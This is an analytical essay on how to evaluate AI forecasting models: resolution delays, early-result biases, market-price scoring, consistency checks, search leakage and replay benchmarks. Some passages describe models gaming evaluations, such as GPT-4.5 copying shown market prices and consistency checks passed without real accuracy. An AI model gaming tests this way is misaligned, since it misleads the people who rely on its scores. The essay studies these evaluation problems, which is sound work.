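Metaculus starts a new main bot tournament every four months and a smaller one, MiniBench, every two weeks. It updates its leaderboard of individual models as questions resolve. The leaderboard counts only forecasts from a model's first year, because models tend to get worse at forecasting as their training data age.

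### New models arrive before the answers

Suppose the leading model typically keeps its lead for about seven weeks. FRI waits 50 days before ranking a model's forecasts on ForecastBench, so a model that takes the lead on its release day will often have lost it by then, and a 90-day question will usually resolve after another model has taken over.

Even when a test's questions close within two weeks, a new model can be released too late to be ranked. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) describes a test that began on 14 September 2026 with questions closing within 14 days. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol after those questions had settled. The researchers could still run the model on the saved material, but they left it out of their ranking because the outcomes were already known.

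### Why the first results can mislead

The first questions to resolve tend to be short-range, so they are not a fair sample of all the questions. Suppose a model enters four ForecastBench rounds, on days 0, 14, 28 and 42. By day 50, the seven-day forecasts from all four rounds have resolved, along with the 30-day forecasts from the first two. If each round has the same number of questions, two thirds of the resolved database forecasts looked only a week ahead, and none looked further than a month. In a seven-day question like the one about protests in Niger, most of the counting period was already over when the forecast was due. FRI adjusts scores for difficulty, but short-range questions still don't test long-range judgement.

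Questions that ask whether an event will happen by a certain date cause another bias. They can resolve "yes" as soon as the event happens but can't resolve "no" until the deadline. Suppose testers ask 100 such questions on 1 January, all with a deadline of 31 December. Forty of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. One forecaster gives every event a probability of 0.4, which is exactly right on average, and another gives every event 0.8.

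| | Resolved by 31 March | Resolved by 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 10 yes, 0 no | 40 yes, 60 no |
| Brier score for always saying 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Brier score for always saying 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

In March the overconfident forecaster looks far better, but by December it is worse than someone who answered 0.5 to every question. Comparing both with the market price doesn't remove the bias. If the price was 0.4 on every question, the overconfident forecaster appears to beat the market by 0.32 in March but loses to it by 0.16 in the end.

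The effect on a study of raters can be just as large. If a model answers "yes" to all 100 questions and raters approve every answer, the approval–correctness gap is zero in March, and the false-approval rate can't be calculated because no answer has yet proved wrong. By December, 60 answers have proved wrong, so the gap is 60 points and the false-approval rate is 100%.

Testers can avoid this by counting each question only when its deadline passes, even if the event happened months earlier. ForecastBench's database questions already work this way because each forecast has a fixed resolution date. For market questions, testers would have to give up the early answers.

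### Asking about the near future

The simplest way to get answers sooner is to ask about events only days away. Many such questions are nearly settled when testers ask them, so Tao and colleagues excluded any with a market price below 10% or above 90%, as well as those closing within 48 hours. They kept 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi and could score 144 of them.

That was too few to distinguish the best models. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had Brier scores between 0.217 and 0.220, and the differences were not significant. Only Claude Sonnet 5, at 0.244, was clearly worse. The market price scored 0.176, better than any of them. Metaculus mentions a smaller live test of 64 markets over 12 days in August 2025, which could not distinguish the AI system from the market.

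Choosing questions that settle quickly also changes which subjects a test covers. Standard sports bets made up more than half of the *ForecastGym* data, and the models came within 0.004 of the market's Brier score on them. Almost all of the models' disadvantage came from other questions, such as those about album sales, review scores and awards. A test with a larger share of sports bets could therefore have made the models look as good as the market.

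Some weaknesses appear only in longer-range forecasts. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) compared two harnesses for Claude Opus 4.8 on resolved questions. The harnesses did equally well on forecasts 30 days ahead, but at 60 days one had a Brier score of 0.154 and the other about 0.145.

Questions whose answers arrive soon can reveal only some persuasive errors. They have real outcomes, so a wrong answer is marked wrong however good its explanation is. But a model's argument that a new policy will reduce crime may convince people for years before anyone can check it, and a set of questions about next week's matches and prices won't include such arguments.

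### Starting a new batch every two weeks

Frequent batches of questions, like those of ForecastBench and MiniBench, let testers include a new model within days of its release. After the first wait, they also provide a steady supply of results, though each question still takes just as long to resolve.

Models released at different times answer different questions, which makes them harder to compare. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the questions the superforecasters answered in July 2024. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that comparing them depends entirely on other models that link the two sets of questions.

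Scores can also move when nothing about the forecaster has changed. Dominus shows that the superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and their advantage over the market price had stayed the same. The index is

100 × (1 − √(C + d))

where C is the market's average Brier score on all the resolved questions, and d is the forecaster's average difference from the market. For the superforecasters, d stayed at −0.0173. C rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 because the pool of resolved questions had become harder, and this alone lowered the index by almost five points. Anyone comparing an old model's index from April with a new model's from August would mistake some of this change for a difference between the models. The difference from the market, d, is safer to compare.

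### Scoring against the market price

ForecastBench's provisional scores used the previous day's market price in place of the outcome. Karger and colleagues justify this by noting that crowd forecasts tend to approach the outcome as the resolution date gets closer. The price is therefore most reliable as a substitute shortly before a question resolves.

Before a question resolves, scoring forecasts against the market price can penalize a forecaster for knowing more than the crowd. Suppose the price is 0.6 and the true chance is 0.9. A model that correctly says 0.9 gets a provisional score of (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, and a model that copies the price gets a perfect 0. Once the question resolves, the first model can expect a score of 0.09 and the copier 0.18, so the provisional ranking is backwards unless the price moves in the meantime.

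Copying is a realistic concern. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market price it had been shown on 26 of 122 questions, and its answers differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point. Provisional scoring would give these answers a nearly perfect score.

A market price is even less useful for marking raters' judgements, because each judgement must be marked right or wrong. Even in a perfectly calibrated market, testers who treat the more likely outcome as correct whenever the price is 0.7 will be wrong 30% of the time.

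Markets sometimes expose a persuasive but mistaken argument. Before the Norwegian central bank's interest rate decision in September 2026, all four models in the *ForecastGym* comparison lowered their forecasts because their notes emphasized weaker inflation. The market moved the other way, and the bank raised rates. But traders read much of the same news as models and raters, so the same bad argument can mislead all of them. The market price then appears to confirm the mistaken answer. Traders who rely on AI forecasts may also share the model's mistakes.

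### Looking for contradictions

Testers can find some errors without waiting for the outcome or consulting a prediction market. They ask a model several related questions and check whether its probabilities are consistent. For example, if a model gives a probability of 0.5 that Trump will win an election and 0.7 that someone else will, it has made an error, because exactly one of these must happen and the probabilities should add up to 1, not 1.2.

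This contradiction guarantees some unnecessary error. If Trump wins, the two Brier scores add up to 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74, and if he loses, to 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Lowering both forecasts by 0.1 would reduce these totals to 0.72 and 0.32. The model therefore loses 0.02 whoever wins. For any forecasts a and b of an event and its opposite, the avoidable loss is

(a + b − 1)² ÷ 2

The check doesn't show which of the two forecasts is further from the truth.

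*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten checks of this kind to forecasters built from eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It measured each contradiction by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against it. The table shows how closely this measure correlated with the forecasters' Brier scores on two sets of questions. A positive number means that forecasters with worse contradictions tended to make worse forecasts.

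| What the model's probabilities should satisfy | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a question get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| "A or B" is compatible with the forecasts for A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| The chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
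| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well in both sets, but the simplest check, on an event and its opposite, gave opposite results in the two sets. A second way of measuring contradictions gave higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Some of the correlation probably reflects general ability, because a stronger model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. But errors on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, were less closely correlated with the Brier scores (0.55 and 0.38), so consistency seems to add some information.

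The evidence has limits. The study covered few forecasters, which are now old, and used questions that had already resolved, though only after the models' training cutoffs. Paleka and colleagues published a further 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, which could show whether the relationship holds over several years. A correlation across forecasters helps predict which model is better on average, but studying false approval requires knowing which individual answers are wrong.

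Once developers train models for consistency, consistency may stop being a useful sign of accuracy. A model that answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites and rewordings, even though its answers contain no information about the outcomes. The researchers also built a program that adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks.

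Persuasive errors can easily pass these checks. If an event has a 30% chance of happening and a model gives it 90%, the model looks consistent as long as it gives a 10% chance to the event not happening. Its expected Brier score is 0.6² + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.57, more than twice as bad as the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. A model may also apply one mistaken explanation to every related question, and raters could trust its answers more because they agree with each other.

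### Which decisions the answers can still inform

Outcomes can inform a launch decision only if the developer starts the test before the launch. ForecastBench accepts anonymous entries, so a company could submit an unreleased model and wait 50 days. If it trained the model further in the meantime, the result would apply only to the earlier version. A developer that can't wait has to use faster evidence. Consistency checks need no outcomes, replays of resolved questions take hours, and tests that use withheld research answers can produce results in about two weeks.

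The first live results arrive after ten days to two weeks. They can reveal a serious failure in time for a developer to delay a wider rollout or warn users, but they can't show which of two similar models is better. The 50-day results are more useful for comparing a model with its predecessor, although by then customers may already be moving to the next model.

A delay of several months does little harm when the goal is to measure a trend across releases. Testers can lock each model's answers and the raters' judgements soon after release, then add the outcomes as they arrive. They should compare all the models at the same horizon, such as 30-day forecasts, because older models have had more time for their slow questions to resolve. One-year results will arrive too late to influence how most models are used, but they can show whether the 30-day results ranked the models correctly.

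## Comparing model releases on resolved questions

A question that was suitable for testing last year's model may not be suitable for this year's, because the outcome may be in the newer model's training data. The 300 questions that Ma and colleagues used resolved between 12 March and 21 September 2026, and the latest knowledge date they recorded for any model was 10 March. Going by these dates, all 300 questions were clean for every model, meaning that no model could have learned an outcome in training. If they had added Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released on 2 September, only questions that resolved in the last 19 days would have been clean for the whole group.

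### Finding questions that are clean for every model

The table covers three models that Tao and colleagues ran in ForecastGym and gives their 2026 release dates. We assume that each outcome became public on the day its question resolved.

| Question settles on | Claude Sonnet 5 (30 June) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (10 September) | GPT-6.1 Sol (29 September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | clean | may know the outcome | may know the outcome |
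| 20 September | clean | clean | may know the outcome |
| 15 October | clean | clean | clean |

The October question is the only one whose answer none of the three models could have seen, because it resolves after the newest model was released. GPT-6.1 Sol reportedly has a training cutoff of April 2026, so it probably doesn't know what happened on 20 September either, but its release date doesn't guarantee this.

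Testers can still ask Claude Sonnet 5 the October question, as long as Anthropic keeps offering that version. With an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, they can keep their own copy.

The older model also has to receive the same evidence as the newer one. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed three months of news to GPT 5.5. Without new articles after the first day, the model's accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.9%. If testers compared an old model's saved forecasts with a new model's forecasts from a week later, a difference of that size could come from the news alone.

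Even when both models are given the same evidence, the older one has older background knowledge. Someone choosing a model today would want the comparison to include this disadvantage, since users will experience it too. It is harder to study whether a developer's training has improved a model's judgement, because that requires separating the effect of judgement from that of background knowledge.

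### Linking batches of unequal difficulty

If the older model is no longer available, testers have only its old scores, and these come from other questions. A raw average then mixes the model's skill with the difficulty of its questions. The usual remedy is to treat each score as a sum:

score = model effect + question effect + error

The question effect is how hard a question is for every forecaster, the model effect is how well a model does once difficulty is taken into account, and the error is whatever remains. ForecastBench's difficulty-adjusted scores rest on this idea. Suppose three models have these average Brier scores on two batches of questions:

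| | Spring batch | Autumn batch |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.12 | did not take part |
| Linking model | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Newer model | did not take part | 0.17 |

The newer model's raw average is 0.05 worse than the older model's. But the linking model scored 0.08 worse in autumn than in spring, so if its ability had not changed, the autumn questions were harder by 0.08. The newer model's expected score in spring would then be 0.17 − 0.08 = 0.09, which is 0.03 better than the older model's score.

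Without the linking model, the scores could equally well come from a worse model on questions of the same difficulty or a better model on harder ones. The two batches therefore need at least one forecaster in common, or a chain of forecasters that connects them through other batches. On ForecastBench's market questions, the market price can serve as the common forecaster because every question has one. Database questions have no market price, so linking their batches depends on models that took part in more than one round.

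One linking model is enough to calculate a difference, but the result is imprecise. In the earlier sample-size example, testers needed 441 shared questions to detect a difference of 0.02 between two models. If one linking model connects them, the calculation uses two differences, one from each batch, so their variances add. Testers then need 882 questions in each batch, or 1,764 in all, to detect the same difference. Several linking models would reduce this number because their errors partly cancel.

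The calculation also assumes that the linking model stays equally good, although models tend to forecast worse as their training data age. If ageing caused 0.02 of the linking model's decline, the autumn questions were only 0.06 harder and the newer model's true lead is 0.01 instead of 0.03. In a replay, a linking model that remembered some spring outcomes would also inflate the newer model's lead, because it would do too well in spring and make the autumn questions look harder than they were.

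A single number for difficulty may not be enough either. Tao and colleagues used a model with access to the outcomes to sort the saved evidence by whether it pointed towards the right answer. The table compares the Brier scores of GPT-5.6 Terra with those of the market price.

| Evidence available at the time | GPT-5.6 Terra | Market price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed towards the outcome | 0.133 | 0.137 | −0.004 |
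| Mixed | 0.266 | 0.222 | +0.044 |
| Pointed the other way | 0.387 | 0.313 | +0.074 |

The model matched the market when the evidence was good but fell far behind when the evidence was misleading. In a batch with more misleading evidence, the model would therefore look worse relative to the market even though neither forecaster had changed, and a constant model effect can't represent that shift.

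Comparing models only on questions they have all answered avoids most of these assumptions. Murphy (2026) takes this approach in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, noting that ForecastBench's adjusted scores come from a different set of questions for each entrant. In April 2026, the superforecasters were scored on 577 resolved questions, Cassi on 1,621 and one Gemini 3 Pro entry on 2,444. Murphy therefore treats comparisons between leaderboard scores as approximate.

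### When the choice of questions gives the answer away

Replay supplies plenty of shared questions, but the fact that a question has already resolved can be a clue to its answer.

Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question that someone might have asked in 2021: "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question had already resolved when testers used it in 2025, the answer had to be "no". A model that realised the question had already resolved could work this out without knowing anything about her health.

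Knowing that a question has already resolved can also reveal that the answer is "yes". One dataset contained questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved so early only if the answer was "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting. In another dataset, whose questions had all resolved by August 2024, at least 10% were trivial for the same reason.

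These shares are large enough to affect a comparison. If a model's average Brier score would otherwise be 0.20 and it answers 10% of the questions perfectly because of such clues, its average improves to 0.18. Testers need 441 shared questions to detect a difference of that size. Giving both models the same questions doesn't solve the problem, because a newer model may be better at noticing that it is in a replay.

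As a remedy, Paleka and colleagues propose keeping a question only if testers could have verified every possible answer by the time of the test. Under this rule, testers would drop the question about the Queen in 2025 but keep it at the end of 2026. The rule leaves fewer questions, especially if the test takes place soon after the models are released.

It also can't add questions that nobody thought to write. Paleka and colleagues imagine a company that closes in early 2025. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked a forecaster about its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been zero. Someone who later writes questions from news reports will probably miss this one, because newspapers stop covering a company that no longer exists. A model that always predicts that companies will survive then loses fewer points than it should.

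### Why date filters are not enough

A model that forecasts from a past date needs documents from that time. Many researchers have used a search engine set to exclude anything published after the date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this method on 393 resolved questions from Metaculus. They collected about 100 pages per question from Google and did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of them. A language model then judged whether each page contained information from after the day the question opened.

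At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. These figures depend on the number of pages, so a model that read only the first five results would find the answer less often. The judge was reasonably reliable. It gave the same rating as human annotators for 76% of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

Some pages had changed since publication. A 2017 database of missile tests passed a filter set to November 2021, although its owners had kept adding launches until 2023. In other cases the article was old but the page around it was new. A 2016 article appeared next to a link about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question. Dates could also be wrong. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A missing event can also be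 a clue. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which suggested that there had been none by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues then had an open-weight model forecast 93 questions from 2025. With pages free of later information, its Brier score was 0.242, almost the same as its 0.244 with no pages. With only the pages that strongly hinted at the answer or revealed it, the score was 0.108. This difference overstates the usual effect of leaked pages, because a real search would mix them with many harmless ones and because the researchers chose only questions for which they had found at least one page with the answer.

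Search results for older questions leak more later information because the pages have had longer to change. Of the pages Google returned for questions opened in 2021, 46% contained later information, compared with 27% for questions opened in 2025. If a team tests every new model on the same old questions with the same date filter, each model may receive more leaked pages than the one before. Scores could then rise from release to release even if forecasting ability stayed the same.

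The order of search results can reveal later information even if every page containing such information is removed. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to dates before December 2018. The Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently, though it became internationally known only during the Covid-19 pandemic. The pages may all have been old, but the search engine seems to have ranked them using what people came to care about later. A model that reads such results learns which of a city's many institutions will matter. Filters can't easily correct this. Paleka and colleagues suggest using an older search algorithm or a simple one that counts words, and accept that it may find worse documents.

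### ForecastGym's saved searches

Tao and colleagues avoid both problems by searching while the questions are still open. For each of their 150 questions, software queried four commercial search services every two days and saved the results. Serper supplies Google's results, Exa searches its own index by meaning, and Tavily and Parallel are designed for AI agents. Each time, a language model planned up to four queries covering the rules for settling the question, the latest news, how often similar events happen, and reasons the expected outcome might not happen. It could add two more queries for a service whose results left gaps.

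Over two weeks, the software collected about 131,000 search results for about $130. Nobody filled in missed collections afterwards. Once the outcomes were known, models read the saved results in their original order and gave a forecast at each step. The researchers hid any result that showed the question's market price so that models couldn't copy it.

To see whether a later search could have replaced this work, they reran two of the original queries for each of 60 settled questions. They ran each query once without a date filter and, where the service allowed it, once with a filter for pages from before the last saved search. A language model that knew the outcomes judged whether the results all but revealed them. Gemini 3.8 Flash then forecast from the filtered results.

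| Source of the results | Outcome all but revealed, no filter | Outcome all but revealed, with filter | Gemini's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved while questions were open | 10% | not applicable | 0.224 |
| Tavily, searched afterwards | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, searched afterwards | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, searched afterwards | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Parallel, searched afterwards | 90% | no suitable filter | not tested |

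The 10% for the saved results is mostly not leakage. It includes false alarms by the judge and outcomes that were already public, such as a review score that had passed the threshold early.

The improvement from 0.224 to 0.080 combines two changes, one of which is the switch from Tavily's results to Exa's. When both scores used Tavily, the improvement was from 0.224 to 0.137. But on the full set of questions, Gemini did almost equally well with saved results from Exa (0.213) and Tavily (0.218), so the choice of service explains little of the improvement. A score of 0.080 is far better than the market's 0.176 on the full set. The change for Serper, measured on only 60 questions, was not statistically significant.

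The filters failed for different reasons. Exa's filter removed every result that Exa dated after the limit but let through results without a date, which made up 61% of the total. With Serper's filter on, 12% of results still had dates after the limit. Tavily gave no dates, so nobody could check its filter.

Even without leaks, Gemini's score with the saved results varied widely by search service, from 0.212 with Parallel to 0.255 with Serper. That spread of 0.043 is larger than the 0.027 between the four ranked models, which all used Tavily. Each spread comes mainly from one poor result. The services differ by only 0.006 without Serper, and the models by only 0.003 without Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5 came close to the other models when it used Exa's results, so its last place with Tavily was partly due to the service. Anyone who compares an old model using one search service with a new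 model using another could easily mistake the service's effect for progress.

A saved batch can also be used to test later models. GPT-6.1 Sol, which the researchers left out of their ranking, scored 0.208 on the same evidence, too close to the scores of the best ranked models to count as better. Without evidence, it scored 0.266, within the range of the other four models. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that it had not memorized the outcomes.

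The main drawback of this design is that the tested models don't search for themselves. A model gets no credit for being able to write better queries, and no model can recover a fact that the planned queries missed. For one album, every service returned sales forecasts of at most 46,000 copies in the first week, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. Where models trailed the market badly, the researchers' automated diagnosis attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. ForecastGym therefore compares how well models use a given set of documents, which is only part of what a forecaster with a search engine does.

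### What other replays freeze

Three other systems keep different parts of the past fixed, and the table compares them with ForecastGym. In all four, a model released after the outcomes became public may have been trained on those outcomes.

| System | What it keeps fixed | Main leak that remains |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastGym | Search results, in the order the services returned them while the questions were open | Almost none through search |
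| Bench to the Future | Web pages collected before each question resolved | In the first edition, today's Google ranked the pages |
| OracleProto | The questions, and a record of each model's searches and results | Later facts that pass the filter |
| FutureSim | News articles, released day by day | Questions written after the events |

*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) gave each of several hundred resolved questions its own collection of tens of thousands of web pages. Models can search this collection freely, which ForecastGym doesn't allow. The paper reports results comparable to those of forecasts made with internet access on questions that were still open. According to El Lahib and colleagues, the system used a live Google search to order the results and then showed only pages from the collection. Models therefore read old text, but its order could reflect later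 knowledge, as in the Wuhan example.

FutureSearch is now on the third edition of its test. One of its descriptions gives 1,907 questions, while its leaderboard gives 2,386, with more yes/no questions but fewer numerical ones. New questions keep the test usable for new models, but scores from different versions aren't directly comparable.

OracleProto searches the live web during the replay. Its software limits the search to dates before the day the question resolves, and a second model then removes any result that mentions a later event. This second model receives neither the question nor the answer. Ma and colleagues contrast this with *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), whose filter receives the answer and may therefore remove legitimate evidence that points to it.

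When Ma and colleagues switched off the second model and relied on the date limit alone, four models' scores rose by 12.65 to 16.35 points out of 100. The best and worst of the 27 configurations in their main test were only 11 points apart. Leaks don't account for the whole rise, because the filter also removes harmless material. It kept only 40% to 43% of the results and rejected anything about a scheduled future event. It once removed a page from September 2025 after wrongly dating it later than April 2026.

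Ma and colleagues also checked 10,000 results that had passed the filter and found later facts in 137 of them, or 1.37%. A model typically read about seven results before it answered, so if these results were spread at random, about 9% of forecasts would have included at least one. They probably cluster around certain questions, which would make the share lower.

FutureSim replaces web access with a fixed archive of 7.36 million news articles from 141 sources. It replays the news from late December 2025 to late March 2026, and models see only articles published up to the current day of the replay. The models can revise their forecasts on 330 questions as the news comes in. Goel and colleagues chose a fixed archive because they had found faults in the date filters of outside search services.

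The researchers wrote the questions afterwards from Al Jazeera articles. News media tend to report things that happened, so the questions are skewed towards such outcomes. DeepSeek V4 Pro often predicted outcomes such as "no new appointment" and lost points for it. Such predictions are often right in ordinary life, so the model's low score may partly reflect how the researchers found their questions.

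The result for GPT 5.5, the strongest model in FutureSim, has a different weakness. Many of the outcomes were public before OpenAI released the model, which came out after GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Only its stated cutoff suggests that it had not learned them. Its top answer was right for 25% of the questions, so widespread memorization is unlikely, but a few remembered outcomes could still have increased its lead over the other models.

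Replays also give conflicting results on how models compare with prediction markets. All the models in ForecastGym trailed the market, but Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, found that their best three agents scored slightly better than the market on 54 Polymarket questions. Their agents could run their own searches, which may have helped them find facts that ForecastGym's fixed queries missed. But the agents searched the live web as well as an archive, and the researchers had to screen the results for later information. With so few questions, a few missed leaks could account for the slight lead.

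None of these replays can hide the outcomes from raters who have followed the news since. To compare approval across releases, testers should put new questions to the old and new models together and have the same raters judge both sets of answers before the questions resolve.

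## Which kinds of task can be checked this way

A model's forecast of an election result can be checked on a known date, but its advice to someone to change jobs can't be checked this way. The table sorts common uses of a chatbot by the outcome, if any, that could show whether an answer was right.

| Task | What could settle it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a public event | The event, under rules written in advance | Whether the stated reasons were sound |
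| Numerical estimate | The official figure, in a named edition | How large an error counts as wrong |
| Predicted result of an experiment | The result the researchers withheld | Whether the experiment itself was right |
| Proof for a new problem | Expert referees, or software that checks formal proofs | Whether the idea is original |
| Code for a new problem | Hidden tests written before the model answers | Faults that the tests miss |
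| Diagnosis | A later biopsy, scan or course of the illness | Patients whom nobody examines further |
| Advice | Usually nothing | What would have happened otherwise |
| Summary | Nothing dated, though a reader can compare it with the original | Whether it kept what was important |
| Explanation | Nothing, except for predictions that follow from it | Everything else in it |
| Writing | Nothing | Readers' approval is most of the standard |

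Numerical estimates, unlike answers to yes/no questions, need a rule for how close they must be to count as correct. *Futurex Online*, a set of forecasting questions for AI agents, includes one on the exact revenue that the chipmaker Analog Devices would report for a quarter of 2026. If testers accept only the exact figure, an estimate that is off by 0.1% counts as wrong, just like one that is off by 50%. Anyone who wants to compare raters' approval with correctness has to set this tolerance before seeing the answers.

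Laboratory tests often show later whether a diagnosis was right, but a model's answer can affect which patients are tested. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 skin spots as harmless, and four of those 80 are cancer. If doctors trust the model and biopsy only the other 20, none of the four errors will be recorded until the patients become ill. A fair test would need a biopsy or a long follow-up for every patient, whatever the model's answer.

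Advice is harder to check, because a person who takes one job never learns how the other would have gone. Summaries are easier. Testers can have the model summarize a document written after its release, so it can't rely on memory, and check each claim in the summary against the document. But this requires a careful reader, who can make the same mistakes as the raters under study.

Models often explain their forecasts, but the outcome shows only whether the forecast was correct. Xu and colleagues exclude commentary without a scorable prediction from their survey. They also warn that a model's reasoning steps can be coherent without supporting its conclusion, which is particularly hard to notice before the outcome is known.

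### How much of everyday use this leaves out

According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, 29% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 asked for practical guidance, such as tutoring or how-to advice, and 24% concerned writing. These two categories and requests for information together made up 77% of messages, so about 24% were requests for information. Programming accounted for 4.2%.

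Guidance and writing make up 53% of consumer ChatGPT use, and most of these tasks have no dated outcome. Even if testers could check every request for information and every programming message, they would cover only about 28% of use, plus whatever they could check from the remaining fifth. The share they can actually check is far smaller, because most requests for information concern old facts that a model may have memorised. The figures are more than a year old, and they probably understate programming because many people use other tools for it.

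OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classes 49% of messages as "Asking", describes this category as growing and highly rated, and concludes that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor. They may be right to, but a high rating shows that users approved of the advice, not that it led to a good outcome. Live tests provide the least evidence about answers of this kind.

### Conflict, sport and finance

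Coverage is uneven even within forecasting. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of ForecastBench's question bank in which 3,220 of 6,402 questions come from one source, the conflict database ACLED. Another 2,027 are market questions. By the counts in the same breakdown, 27% of these are about sports, 17% politics, 11% business and economics, and 4% health. Polymarket supplies 468 of the 551 sports questions. Paleka and colleagues add that markets tend to favour American politics and events.

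Karger and colleagues drew equally from each source, so the bank's imbalance does not carry over to the question sets that models answer. But equal sampling creates a different distortion, because DBnomics, an economic database that had 52 questions in the bank, gets the same weight as ACLED, which had 3,220.

The sources were still the same nine in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) described them. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* gives an idea of the recent mix. In its sample of 400 ForecastBench questions, the three largest topics were financial markets (76 questions), sports and entertainment (69), and geopolitics and conflict (66), which together made up 53%. ACLED was the source of 40 questions. Conflict no longer dominates, but the range of subjects is still narrow. FRI plans to update the database questions in autumn 2026 and add questions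 that ask for a range of values instead of yes or no.

Many market questions are also nearly settled. Dominus found that half had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Raters will seldom approve a wrong answer to such a question unless the model argues for the unlikely side.

### Writing questions from the news

Drawing questions from news articles avoids limiting them to topics that people bet on. Of the 345 questions that Chi and colleagues collected, 248 came from articles and 97 from Polymarket. Health accounts for 16% of the set, compared with under 5% of ForecastBench's question bank, though politics, culture and health together still make up 58%. The set also includes some questions about quantities and dates, but 69% are yes/no.

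The models' accuracy on this benchmark doesn't show whether news questions are harder than market questions, because the formats differ. Using news also adds only the topics that newspapers report. A health question made from an article is likely to be about an outbreak or a regulator's decision, and rarely about whether a particular patient should stop taking a drug.

### Conditional questions

People deciding whether to do something usually want to know what will happen if they do it. An example of a conditional question is "If the central bank raises interest rates in June, will unemployment be above 5% in December?" If the bank doesn't raise rates in June, the question has no answer and testers have to cancel it.

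A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, so most questions about unlikely conditions never get a score. In the earlier example, testers needed 441 scored questions to detect a difference of 0.02 between two models' Brier scores. If each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, they need to ask about 4,410 questions to get that many. When a government chooses one of five policies, at most one of the five conditional forecasts can be scored.

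The paired questions in ForecastBench's original design are a partial solution. From a forecaster's probabilities for the combinations of two events X and Y, testers can calculate the conditional probability:

P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) ÷ P(X)

Combinations resolve even if X doesn't happen, but then they don't test the conditional forecast. Suppose two forecasters both give X a probability of 0.1. One thinks Y would be 90% likely if X happened, and the other thinks 10%. The first gives 0.09 to "X and Y" and 0.01 to "X without Y", and the second gives the same two numbers the other way round. If X doesn't happen, both combinations resolve "no", and both forecasters get the same total squared error, 0.09² + 0.01² = 0.0082.

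FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Those systems are now old, and FRI is working on a new test. Researchers in the field reportedly expect gradual improvement and think AI still trails top superforecasters on such questions.

### Causal questions

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what an action would cause. Suppose 100 cities are deciding whether to hire more police. Crime is already rising in 50 of them, of which 40 hire, and falling in the other 50, of which only 10 hire. In every city, hiring makes a rise in crime 20 percentage points less likely.

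| | Chance of a rise if the city hires | Chance of a rise if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Crime already going up | 60% (40 cities) | 80% (10 cities) |
| Crime already going down | 10% (10 cities) | 30% (40 cities) |
| All cities | 50% | 40% |

A model given only whether a city hired more police should forecast 50% for cities that did and 40% for the rest. Over many cities these forecasts would score well. A mayor who read them as advice would conclude that more police cause more crime, although in this example more police prevent crime in every city. If the model explained its forecasts by claiming that police cause crime, the outcomes would seem to confirm that mistake.

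Randomised experiments can settle causal questions, at least for the average participant, so withheld trial results are probably the best material for testing causal claims. FRI is also trying Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. Whether skill in the game carries over to real economies or wars is unknown.

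### Long-horizon questions

ForecastBench includes market questions such as "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?", but it has not existed long enough for any of its database forecasts of three or more years ahead to resolve.

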